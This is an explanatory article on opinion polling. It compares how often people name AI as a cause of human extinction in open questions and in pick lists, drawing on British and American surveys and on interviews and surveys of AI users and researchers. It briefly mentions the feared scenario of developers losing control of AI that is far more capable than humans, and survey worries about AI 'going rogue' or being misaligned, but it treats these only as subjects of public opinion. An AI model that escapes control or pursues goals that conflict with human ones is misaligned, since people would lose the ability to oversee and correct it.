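# Why survey respondents mention AI extinction risk less often when they are not prompted

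## The gap between prompted and unprompted answers

When pollsters ask people to name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, fewer name artificial intelligence (AI) than choose it from a list. The clearest figures come from Great Britain, where 17% of adults chose AI from a list in 2023 and about 9% wrote it in unprompted in a 2024 survey. The difference could mean that many people worry about AI but don't mention it unless prompted, or that people who had barely worried about AI choose it when they see it on a list.

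ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* loosely groups the possible causes of human extinction into exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, and anthropogenic threats, such as war. AI is anthropogenic because people build it. The usual worry is that developers will make systems far more capable than humans and then lose control of them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. These numbers are personal guesses, because there is no scientific way to determine the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Some people who estimate the odds of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others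 include the collapse of civilisation.

Pollsters ask about AI and extinction using open or closed questions. Respondents answer open questions in their own words and closed questions by choosing from options or using a given scale. One kind of closed question is the pick list, from which respondents choose one or more items. An unprompted mention here means that someone names AI as a cause of extinction, or extinction as a danger of AI, when the question did not make that link.

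### The open survey of 2024

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked adults in Great Britain to "list three things that you think would be most likely to lead to" human extinction "in the next 100 years" (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*). Respondents wrote their answers in three blank spaces. Open questions like this are expensive because people take time to write their answers, so Rethink Priorities left it out of its large Pulse survey and ran it as a separate two-minute survey.

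The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies (£0.30 for this one). Prolific set census-based quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. People learned the subject only after entering the survey, which makes it less likely that those with a special interest in extinction signed up. Of the 1,496 people who began, Elsey and Moss removed 4 who failed an attention check, 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, and 5 who wrote nonsense or nothing, leaving 1,452.

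To count the free-text answers, Elsey and Moss then drew up 18 categories of risk, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. They gave each distinct answer to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model made by OpenAI, which assigned a category and rated how well the answer fitted it. They then gave the model each answer again with the chosen category and its definition, and it rated whether the choice was appropriate. A human coder reviewed the results, sorted by category and fit, and confirmed or changed each one. The AI category covered any reference to robots, AI or artificial intelligence. Answers that mentioned only "technology" went into a separate category, so the figure for AI includes only explicit mentions and may leave out a few people who had AI in mind.

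Finally, Elsey and Moss weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election, so that each group counted in proportion to its share of British adults. This weighting cannot correct for any other differences between people who join an online panel and people who don't. If panel members know more about AI than other people of the same age and education, the figure for AI will be too high.

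Respondents most often named climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and cosmic events such as asteroids and solar flares (25%). Natural disasters reached 10% and AI 9%, or roughly 130 people. The Existential Risk Observatory had asked a similar open question, and 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. Mentions of AI did not differ much between groups. Men tended to name it slightly more often than women, but the estimate was compatible with no difference, and education made no clear difference either. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name it most. Elsey and Moss concluded that extinction from AI is not a completely niche concern, though it ranks well behind nuclear war and climate change. They also noted that their question measures only whether people see something as a potential cause of extinction,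 not how probable they think it is.

### YouGov's pick list

Elsey and Moss took the prompted figure from the polling company YouGov, which has asked Britons about the causes of extinction since 2016. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 17% of Britons chose "robots/artificial intelligence". The most common choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). According to Field's catalogue entry, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, 2,076 adults answered online from 31 May to 1 June 2023.

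In an earlier wave, YouGov (2022) asked respondents which causes, "if any", were the most likely to cause human extinction, and told them to select up to three. The list had ten named causes, ranging from nuclear war to "the bees dying out", along with "other" and "don't know". Only 2% chose an alien invasion, so people did not tick items at random. Choosing AI from this list therefore reflects some judgement, even if not much prior thought.

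The figure for AI had been far lower before 2023, at 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022. YouGov connected the jump to a statement from the Center for AI Safety that was making headlines at the time of the survey. Senior figures in the field had endorsed the statement, which called for safeguards against AI to have the same priority as those against pandemics and nuclear war.

Answers to this question follow the news closely. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, YouGov found that the share of Britons choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61% within weeks, while the shares for every other cause barely changed. American figures for AI have also moved. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 US adults in August of that year, 16% picked robots or AI from nearly the same list. A month later, in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), 12% of 1,101 adults did, a drop about as large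 as sampling error alone could produce. The 17% figure therefore comes from a single, unusual week in Britain.

### Why 9% and 17% are not directly comparable

The two surveys were conducted fourteen months apart on different online panels, and their questions differ in more than whether they include a list. Only Rethink Priorities set a time limit, of 100 years. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the figure for AI. The limit would not affect people who think of AI as a danger of the coming decades, but people who picture robots in a distant future might leave them out because of it. YouGov also let people answer "don't know", as 14% did in January 2022, while Rethink Priorities asked everyone for three answers.

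The order of questions may also matter. In the January 2022 wave, just before showing the list, YouGov asked whether extinction was more likely to result from technology, such as AI or nuclear weaponry, or from an environmental cause. If YouGov kept that order in 2023, its 17% comes from people who had already been prompted to think about extinction by AI before they saw the list. But the American survey of August 2025 produced 16%, and its pick list came first among the questions that YouGov published.

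The easiest difference to analyze is the number of answers per person. Of the 1,452 people in the open survey, 1,302 named exactly three risks. YouGov's respondents could also give three but mostly did not. The percentages for all the causes in the January 2022 table, leaving out "don't know", add up to about 203%, so the average respondent picked about two. Elsey and Moss inferred the same for 2023. People who give more answers are more likely to mention any particular cause, so this difference tended to raise the open survey's percentages for every risk, including AI.

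A rough correction is to divide the percentage of people who name a cause by the average number of answers per person, which gives that cause's share of all answers. AI's share is 3% in the open survey (9% divided by 3) and 8.5% in the closed survey (17% divided by 2). The correction widens the gap between the surveys, with AI's figure in the closed survey going from a little under twice its figure in the open survey to nearly three times.

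| Cause | Open, 2024: % of people | Closed, 2023: % of people | Open: % of answers (÷ 3) | Closed: % of picks (÷ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or robots | 9 | 17 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Climate change | 58 | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42 | 55 | 14 | 27.5 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 29 | 12 | 14.5 |
| Cosmic events (closed: meteor or asteroid) | 25 | 20 | 8 | 10 |

The correction is only approximate. A tenth of the open respondents named fewer than three risks, so the true divisor is about 2.8 or 2.9, which raises the share for AI slightly above 3%. People also probably don't spread their third answer over the causes in the same way as their first two, as the method assumes. A third answer is likely to be less obvious than the first, and AI is one of the less obvious causes, so allowing three answers should have favored AI over climate change. If so, dividing by three understates the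 gap.

Climate change showed the opposite pattern in the uncorrected figures, with 58% of respondents naming it freely and only 38% choosing it from the list. An open question therefore does not lower the figure for every risk. After correcting for the number of answers, however, the figure for climate change was 19% in both surveys, and the differences for pandemics and cosmic events were small. The extra answers in the open survey can explain why climate change did better there, but not why AI did worse.

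Nuclear war's share also falls by about half, but the categories do not match. Elsey and Moss counted general references to war or world war separately from nuclear weapons, whereas the only war on YouGov's list is nuclear war. When Elsey and Moss combined the two categories, 75% of people had mentioned at least one. Dividing by three gives 25% of answers, close to the 27.5% on YouGov's list.

Some other causes also do better when they appear on a list. In January 2022, 23% of Britons picked "an extreme seismic event (volcano / tsunami)" from YouGov's list. In the open survey, all natural disasters together, including storms and fires, came to 10%. That is a fall from 11% of picks to 3% of answers, about the same as for AI. The surveys were two and a half years apart, so this comparison deserves less weight than the others, but it counts against explanations that treat AI as a special case.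 Embarrassment is also unlikely to explain this fall, since hardly anyone would be embarrassed to write "volcano". Part of the gap for AI may therefore arise because a list reminds people of causes they find plausible but seldom think of.

None of this can show that the format of the question caused the gap, because nobody randomly assigned respondents to a format. To test that, a pollster would take a single sample in a single week, randomly give half of it the open question and half the pick list, and keep the time limit and the number of answers the same, so that the two groups differed only by chance and by format. When Rethink Priorities posted its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked for more systematic work on how answers vary with the way the question is asked. Without such work, the size of the gap remains uncertain, but its direction is reasonably secure because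 the gap is large relative to the sampling error of both surveys and grows under the one correction that the figures allow.

The size of the gap has probably changed since 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%). In Britain, LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium finding that almost one adult in four had stopped using AI or was using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Neither survey repeated the open question from 2024, but a risk that is so much in the news should come to mind more easily than it did then.

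### Two explanations, and the word "under-report"

Elsey and Moss thought that the higher figure for AI on the list might be informative because the number of answers should have lowered it. They offered two possible reasons, both of which they called speculative. One is that people do not spontaneously entertain the idea that AI could end humanity but find it plausible once somebody suggests it. The other is self-censorship, in which people think of AI and believe it is a valid answer but leave it out for fear of looking silly. A list would reduce the embarrassment, since an option the pollster has printed is evidently acceptable to choose.

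The survey cannot show whether respondents who didn't mention AI never thought of it or thought of it but wrote "asteroid" instead. Some may consider AI a real danger but rank three others above it. The gap may also come from the closed question, if seeing a list leads people to express more concern than they have.

This last possibility makes it contentious to say that people "under-report" AI extinction risk in open questions. A patient who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and tells the doctor ten is under-reporting, because the answer can be compared with the actual number. There is no such record for an opinion about AI, so calling the open answers under-reported treats the prompted figure as the true one. It is not obvious which prompted figure to use. In the YouGov survey in which 17% of Britons put AI among the most likely causes of extinction, 64% said the government should be making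 contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent gave AI a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100, yet the most common answer was around 1%. Each of these figures measures something different, and each would imply a different amount of under-reporting.

Some readers of such polls think the prompted answers are too high. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argued that respondents don't take questions literally but interpret them based on what the pollster seems interested in and what they themselves want to signal. The commenter predicted that this slightly raises recorded concern. This is one person's guess, but it fits the 9% and 17% figures as well as the idea that half of the worried respondents don't mention the risk unless prompted.

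Elsey and Moss did not favor either format in general. They observed that an open question keeps people from selecting a risk they had never heard of, but that this is not always an advantage, because a researcher may want to know how people judge a risk once they are aware of it. Someone who first meets the idea of extinction by AI on YouGov's list, finds it plausible and ticks the box has answered honestly. But the 17% figure doesn't show whether such respondents were already worried about AI.

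## The steps between a belief and a survey answer

A person can believe that AI might end humanity and still not write it down when a pollster asks for causes of extinction. To find out where the belief gets lost, one first has to be exact about what the person believes. Reports of AI polls often run five things together:

- awareness, or having heard that AI might cause human extinction
- possibility, or thinking that this could happen
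- likelihood, or thinking that it has a good chance of happening
- worry, or feeling troubled by it
- priority, or putting it ahead of other problems.

Joan, an invented respondent, is a retired bus driver who heard on the radio that AI could cause human extinction. She thinks it could happen but puts the odds at one in fifty. She feels uneasy when somebody raises the subject and otherwise never thinks about it. She wants the government to fix hospital waiting times. Joan is aware of the risk, believes it is possible and worries about it a little, but she doesn't think it is likely and gives it no priority. One poll would count her as concerned about AI ending humanity and another as not caring.

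Awareness questions in polls are usually about AI in general, so they don't measure how many people have heard of the extinction risk. Someone could have read a lot about chatbots without reading anything about extinction. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults how much they knew about AI, and 14% said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Weighted Toplines* (2026) includes a similar question about what people have heard, read or seen about AI.

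People can also think extinction is possible without thinking it likely. When YouGov asked 1,000 American adults in April 2023 how likely AI was to end the human race, only 10% called it impossible, but 44% called it at least somewhat likely. The other 46% thought it unlikely or weren't sure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said extinction by AI was likely. Three months later, a Politico poll had respondents choose between levels of risk instead. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up 63%, the majority in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*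 (2026). Warnings from AI researchers were in the news that week and may have raised the figure, and "destroy humanity" can mean more than extinction. But much of the gap between 27% and 63% probably exists because people can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

How much people worry about a threat depends on more than how likely they think it is. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, slightly more people were concerned (46%) than thought it likely (44%). The question about concern is ambiguous, since some people will answer by how probable the outcome is and others by how terrible it would be.

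People can also worry about a risk when asked about it but hardly ever at other times. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than fifty studies and found that Americans reported fear and worry when researchers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, but most seldom thought about it. In one of the studies, Pittsburgh residents put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three.

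The gap between believing in the risk and mentioning it is widest when surveys ask about priorities. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI. About 2% did both, so most of those who listed AI apparently had some other danger in mind. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which calls for making extinction risk from AI "a global priority". Respondents could agree with that statement without choosing AI over other issues, whereas voters limited to two top issues had to leave another one out to list AI.

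Respondents to the 2024 open question were asked to name the three causes most likely to lead to extinction. Their answers show how they rank the causes by likelihood, which isn't exactly any of these five things, and even a person who considers extinction almost impossible can rank AI first. A person who gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction can leave it out because three other causes seem more likely.

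### From question to answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four stages: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, judging it, and reporting an answer. Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski developed this account in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), and Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller steps within each stage.

Joan first has to understand the question. She may take "extinction" to mean that every human dies, or she may include a collapse that leaves a few survivors. She also has to notice the question's 100-year limit.

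Next, Joan searches her memory. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, compared this stage to drawing a sample that over-represents the most accessible beliefs. An idea's accessibility depends partly on how recently and how often a person has used it, which may have little to do with how firmly they believe it. Joan saw a report on Ukraine last night, so she thinks of nuclear war, then climate change and another Covid. She heard the radio programme about AI months ago, so AI may not occur to her, especially in a two-minute survey that gives her little reason to keep searching.

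If AI does occur to Joan, she has to judge whether it is a more likely cause of extinction than the ones she has already thought of. She might rank it fourth.

Finally, Joan reports her answer. If the question were closed, she would fit her judgment to one of the options. Because it is open, she has to formulate the answer herself, as Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues pointed out in *Background Papers*. She may also edit what she reports. Tourangeau and Rasinski described the final answer as a possible compromise between a person's judgment and the pull of consistency or social pressure. Joan might think of AI and rank it third, but type "asteroid" because she pictures a stranger reading the word "robots".

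People don't always go through the stages in order, and some settle on an answer before hearing the whole question. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still found the account useful but acknowledged that it neglects motivation and the social side of an interview. Both matter here. For example, a respondent who wants to finish quickly will fill the three blanks with whatever comes to mind first.

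### The stages as a formula

For the extinction question, the stages can be turned into a product:

share who mention AI = share who believe it a possible cause × chance that it comes to mind × chance that it makes the top three × chance that they write it down

Each chance applies only to the people who got through the step before it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 adults believe AI could cause extinction. If the idea comes to mind for half of them during the survey, 300 are left. If half of those place it in their top three, 150 are left, and if 60% of those write it down, 90 people mention AI. That is 9%, the same as in the open survey, though the numbers used to reach it are invented. The final share is small even though no step loses more than half of the people who reach it.

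The result also depends on who counts as a believer. If Britons in 2024 held the same views as Americans in 2023, up to 90% of them thought extinction by AI was possible, and one in ten of those believers wrote it down. If only the 44% who thought it at least somewhat likely count as believers, the share is one in five.

The formula leaves out people who write "AI" to fill the third blank without believing it is a risk, but there are probably few of them. A bigger complication is that the factors affect one another. People who think AI is likely to cause extinction tend to remember the risk more easily and rank it higher. If a news story reminds many people who only half believe in the risk, more people will think of AI, but a smaller share of them will put it in their top three, because the newly reminded tend to rank it lower.

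Whether respondents name AI depends on how they see other threats as well as how they see AI. Elsey and Moss suggested that Reform UK voters may have named AI most only because far fewer of them named climate change, which left them a blank to fill. The pattern is similar in the United States. When YouGov asked people to pick from a list in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change. The difference for AI is small enough that chance may explain it. But YouGov found a year later that liberals were more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, so a group that worries more about AI does not necessarily pick it more often.

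### What a pick list changes

A pick list brings AI to mind for nearly everyone who reads it to the end. It probably also makes people who think of AI more likely to report it, because ticking a box is easier and less embarrassing than writing the answer out.

The list's effect on AI's ranking is harder to predict. The list also reminds people of asteroids and volcanoes, which may push AI down, but it leaves out some risks that people name on their own. Someone who writes "nuclear war", "world war" and "pollution" has used every blank, but only nuclear war is on YouGov's list, so the same person would have two picks left. YouGov's respondents used about two picks on average, so many of them would have left the extra picks unused.

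A list also draws answers from people who had no view on the subject before they saw it. Tourangeau and Rasinski showed how this can happen by asking about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After a run of neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favored the bill and 62.5% answered "don't know". When the question came right after a block of questions about inflation, those figures were 27.5% and 55%. Some people had evidently taken the bill for a measure against inflation and formed an opinion on the spot. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the question explained the issue.

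Someone who has never considered extinction by AI, and who finds "robots / artificial intelligence" on a list of likely causes, can likewise infer that it belongs there. YouGov's "don't know" option gives such people another way to answer, and 10% took it in August 2025, but others may still tick a box. The formula for a pick list therefore needs an extra term:

share who pick AI = (share who believe it a possible cause × chance that it makes their picks × chance that they tick it) + share with no prior view who tick it

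YouGov's 2023 poll offers some evidence that naming a cause changes answers. Before the questionnaire mentioned any cause, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were at least that concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, and 46% about AI causing it. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about the end of the human race, so the general figure should have been at least 66%. YouGov concluded that mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to report concern. The percentages can't show whether the mention reminded people of a worry they already had or gave them a new one.

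### Why one percentage cannot separate the explanations

Suppose that 17% of people believe in AI extinction risk and would rank it among their top three risks. If it comes to mind for only 53% of them and all of those report it, 9% of people mention AI (0.17 × 0.53 ≈ 0.09). The result is also 9% if it comes to mind for all of them but only 53% report it, or if 73% think of it and 73% of those report it. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because many sets of values fit the data equally well and we can't tell from the data which set is true.

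The same difficulty applies to all four explanations of the gap. In the table, 34% of people believe AI could cause extinction. That number and the percentages in the other columns are invented, and every row produces 9% on the open question and 17% on the list.

| Explanation | Comes to mind | Makes the top three | Written down | Why the list gives 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk does not come to mind | 53% | 50% | 100% | It reminds the other believers |
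| People rank it below other causes | 100% | 26% | 100% | It has fewer strong rivals, so 50% of believers pick AI |
| People withhold it | 100% | 50% | 53% | It removes the embarrassment |
| The closed question overstates concern | 100% | 26% | 100% | Another 8% of people, with no prior view, tick AI |

People's ranking of AI below other causes can explain why so many who call extinction by AI possible, or even likely, don't mention it. It can explain why the figure rises from 9% without a list to 17% with one only if people rank AI differently on the two questions.

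When the closed question overstates concern, the open question still works properly. The row for this case has the same percentages as the row for ranking, and the two cases differ only in which respondents tick the box on the list.

Having both figures doesn't solve the problem, because the open-ended question has four unknown factors, and the list adds unknown new values for ranking and reporting, plus an unknown share of people with no prior view. Joan's answers wouldn't settle it either, because she would write "nuclear war, climate change, another Covid" whether she forgot about AI, ranked it fourth or felt silly typing it. Separating these possibilities requires a survey that changes only one step.

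## What people say about AI when no options are offered

Pollsters who ask open questions offer no options, but their wording can still supply part of the answer. To mention AI extinction risk, a person has to connect AI with extinction. Someone asked what could cause human extinction only has to think of AI, and someone asked what worries them about AI only has to think of extinction. Someone asked to name the most important problem facing the country has to think of both.

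The meaning of a low figure depends on the question. When a pollster asks Joan, the invented bus driver, what could cause human extinction, she names something other than AI. When the pollster asks what worries her about AI, she might say scam phone calls, because the question covers everything that could go wrong with AI. When asked for the country's most important problem, she names hospital waiting times. None of her answers shows that she thinks extinction by AI is possible.

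### Asking what could cause human extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same extinction question five times since December 2022. The group tries to make the public more aware of existential risk, which includes human extinction and, in many uses, other catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Participants list, in order of probability, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The Observatory recruits them on Prolific, as Rethink Priorities did for its British survey, and accepts only adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English. It counts participants as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI or a similar term, such as "robots" or "computers", but not if they only list "technology".

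| Wave | Participants | Named AI | Margin of error (95%) | Rise since previous wave, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | about 350 | 7% | ±3 points | – |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12% | ±3 points | 2.4 |
| April 2024 | 300 | 15% | ±4 points | 1.0 |
| December 2025 | 300 | 24% | ±5 points | 2.8 |
| Summer 2026 | 300 | 34% | ±5 points | 2.7 |

The Existential Risk Observatory gives 300 as its usual sample size, but for April 2023 it reported 350 participants, in seven groups of 50 that each read or watched a different news item about AI risk. The 12% comes from their answers before they saw the item. The December 2022 wave also used seven items, so it was probably the same size. The report on those two waves gives the growth from 6.9% to 12.3% as 178%, but the correct figure is 78%, because 12.3 is 178% of 6.9.

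With samples of 300, chance can noticeably affect the results. The standard error of a difference measures how far apart two such surveys would typically be if opinion hadn't changed. For the last two waves, it is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300), or about 3.7 percentage points. The rise of 10 points, from 24% to 34%, is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys. The size of the rise is much less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from 3 to 17 points. The rise from 12% to 15% is only one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The rise from the first wave to the last is nearly nine standard errors.

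These calculations account only for random sampling error. They assume that the same kinds of people join Prolific and choose the study each time, and that those people resemble other Americans. The Observatory calls the method rough and noticed that some participants contradict themselves or don't take all the questions seriously. It doesn't consider the 34% figure very meaningful by itself and puts more weight on the upward trend.

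The label "aware" is also stronger than the question supports. In a comment on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a reader objected that participants may know of the risk but consider other risks more likely. The author agreed in principle but doubted that this mattered much, arguing that most people find extinction almost absurd and that few have three other possible causes they take seriously. The British survey gives some reason to doubt that argument, since nine in ten respondents named three risks, usually not including AI.

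The Observatory considered its question better than asking for a probability. When it also asked for one, many participants gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk at all. However, the trends from the two questions were usually similar.

The American figures conflict with the British ones, which suggest that people mention AI less often when they are not prompted. In August 2025, 16% of Americans picked AI from YouGov's list, and 12% did in September. In December, 24% of the Observatory's participants named it without a list, which is higher than either YouGov figure by more than chance would explain.

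Part of the reversal comes from the number of answers. The Observatory asked for three, and if YouGov's American respondents picked about two each, as the British ones did, AI made up 8% of the answers to the open question and 6–8% of the picks from the list. After this rough correction, the two formats give similar results, whereas in Britain AI's share was nearly three times as high on the list. The Observatory's participants may also be unusually alert to AI. In April 2024, 15% of them named it, compared with 9% in the British survey a few months later, though the two countries could simply differ. The American comparison mixes different panels and, like the British one, is not an experiment. But it suggests that the gap may be specific to Britain, or to 2023 and 2024, and that open questions may not produce lower figures everywhere.

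### Asking what worries people about AI

When pollsters mention AI themselves, respondents no longer have to think of it. They still seldom mention extinction.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is probably the largest collection of answers given without a list of options. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude asked them what they most wanted AI to do for them and later whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", with follow-up questions that depended on their answers. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the concerns into categories, and one interview could count towards several.

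Existential risk came up in 6.7% of the interviews. That category also includes worries that AI will become uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned with humanity (pursuing goals that conflict with human ones), so the share who mentioned extinction itself must be lower. 27% worried about AI being unreliable, 22% about jobs and the economy, and 22% about people losing their autonomy. About 11% had no concerns. The average respondent raised 2.3 concerns, so existential risk made up about 3% of all concerns raised.

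The interview didn't encourage people to think about extinction. Someone who has just said they want AI to handle their email, and is then asked about AI going against that wish, will probably think of an AI that handles email badly. Anthropic also noted that its interviewees had found AI useful enough to keep using, and may have put less effort into later questions.

Around the same time, Anthropic (2026) ran a closed survey on the same subject. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, many of whom didn't use AI, from 1 November to 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked each one that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. By that measure, 64% were worried about job loss, and at least a quarter were worried about each of the other harms.

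Anthropic's summary gives no exact percentage for people worried about AI "going rogue", the harm closest to existential risk, but the other results imply that it was at least 25%. It was also below 50%, since only job loss, dependence on AI for thinking, and misinformation worried a majority.

| Worry | Open interviews: % of Claude users | Closed survey: % of Americans | Closed ÷ open |
|---|---|---|---|
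| Jobs | 22 | 64 | 2.9 |
| Dependence on AI for thinking | 16 | 56 | 3.4 |
| Misinformation | 14 | 52 | 3.8 |
| Existential risk (closed: AI "going rogue") | 7 | 25–50 | 3.7–7.5 |

All four worries were far more common in the closed survey, but the published figures don't show whether the list raised existential risk more than the others. If the true figure for going rogue was near 25%, the list raised it about as much as it raised misinformation, and existential risk needs no separate explanation. If it was near 50%, the list raised existential risk about twice as much as the others, which would suggest that people are especially likely to leave it out when they answer in their own words.

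The two groups of respondents also differed. Claude users have chosen to use AI, and in the closed survey, Americans who used AI every day at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm. This can account for only part of the difference, which persists between more similar groups. Among Americans who used AI daily at work, 54% worried about job loss when they saw it on the list, while about 25% of the North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy.

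Most of the remaining difference probably arises because interviewees had to think of concerns themselves, while survey respondents only had to recognise them. Three harms worried more than half of Americans and the other seventeen worried at least a quarter each, so the average respondent must have had roughly six worries or more. Few interviewees would have listed that many unless the interviewer kept asking.

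AI researchers, who have surely heard of the extinction risk, seldom name it as their main worry either. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report a survey that their team at University College London ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive, and about 7.6% started the survey. Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

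Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, or about 126. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, which puts them on one side of a dispute about how to survey experts.

Because of the question's wording, the 3.4% figure measures only how many researchers put existential risk first. The others may worry about it a great deal or not at all. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but thinks deepfakes are already ruining elections can truthfully answer "misinformation". One of the others wrote that they were worried about misuse by people, not a superintelligent AI gone rogue, but most answers don't show whether the researcher had considered that scenario.

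About 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The survey didn't define artificial general intelligence, but it usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Even among those who thought it was inevitable, a large majority named a different worry. All of these answers date from mid-2024, so they may not reflect what researchers would write now.

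### Asking for the most important problem

The American polling company Gallup has asked Americans for about ninety years what they think is the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words, and the question mentions neither AI nor extinction. In 2025 Gallup asked a version of this question in 107 countries. An average of 23% of people named the economy, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek news report. The next most common answers were work, politics and safety, each named by less than half as many people. About a third of Americans named politics and government, which set them apart from most other nations, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

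AI was not among the leading answers worldwide. This is weak evidence about people's views on extinction, because someone who is sure that AI will cause human extinction in 2060 can still consider the economy the most important problem today. The question is also about one country, although extinction would affect all of them.

*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the 2026 American midterm elections. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, even though it was on the list they chose from. The percentage would probably be smaller if the question offered no list and allowed only one answer.

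If more people start to name AI as the most important problem, pollsters won't know how many of them are thinking of extinction. An unemployed translator and someone who fears human extinction could both answer "AI". To tell them apart, pollsters would have to ask respondents why they consider AI a problem and report the reasons separately.

### How coding moves the count

Researchers have to group open-ended answers into categories, a step called coding, before they can report percentages. Different coding choices can produce different figures for AI from the same answers.

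The simplest problem is that some answers are vague. Like Elsey and Moss, the Observatory leaves "technology" out of its AI count. In a sample of 300, if nine people wrote "technology" and meant AI, the Observatory's figure would be three percentage points too low.

A fixed rule for counting answers should keep the survey waves comparable as long as people's vocabulary stays the same. But someone who pictured a machine takeover might have written "technology" in 2022 and, after years of news about AI, would probably write "AI" in 2026. The count would then go up even if that person's fears hadn't changed. This change in wording could explain a few percentage points of the rise from 7% to 34%, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

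Some answers about AI fit more than one category. Anthropic filed autonomous military systems and biological weapons under malicious use, which 13% of interviewees raised. If an interviewee feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague that kills everyone, Claude could have counted the answer as malicious use, existential risk or both. Similarly, when asked about extinction, someone who expects AI to start a nuclear war may write only "nuclear war", and no coder could tell that the respondent had AI in mind.

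Similar opinions can look different when one study uses broad categories and another uses narrow ones. O'Donovan and colleagues coded "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%), and also had codes for advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Anthropic would have put most worries about uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned AI into its single category for existential risk. Merging the codes for existential risk, alignment and control, and advanced AI gives a figure for researchers of between 4.0% and 9.4%, depending on how many answers received more than one of these codes. The 6.7% from Anthropic's interviews lies inside that range, so there is no good evidence that Claude users raise the subject more often than researchers do.

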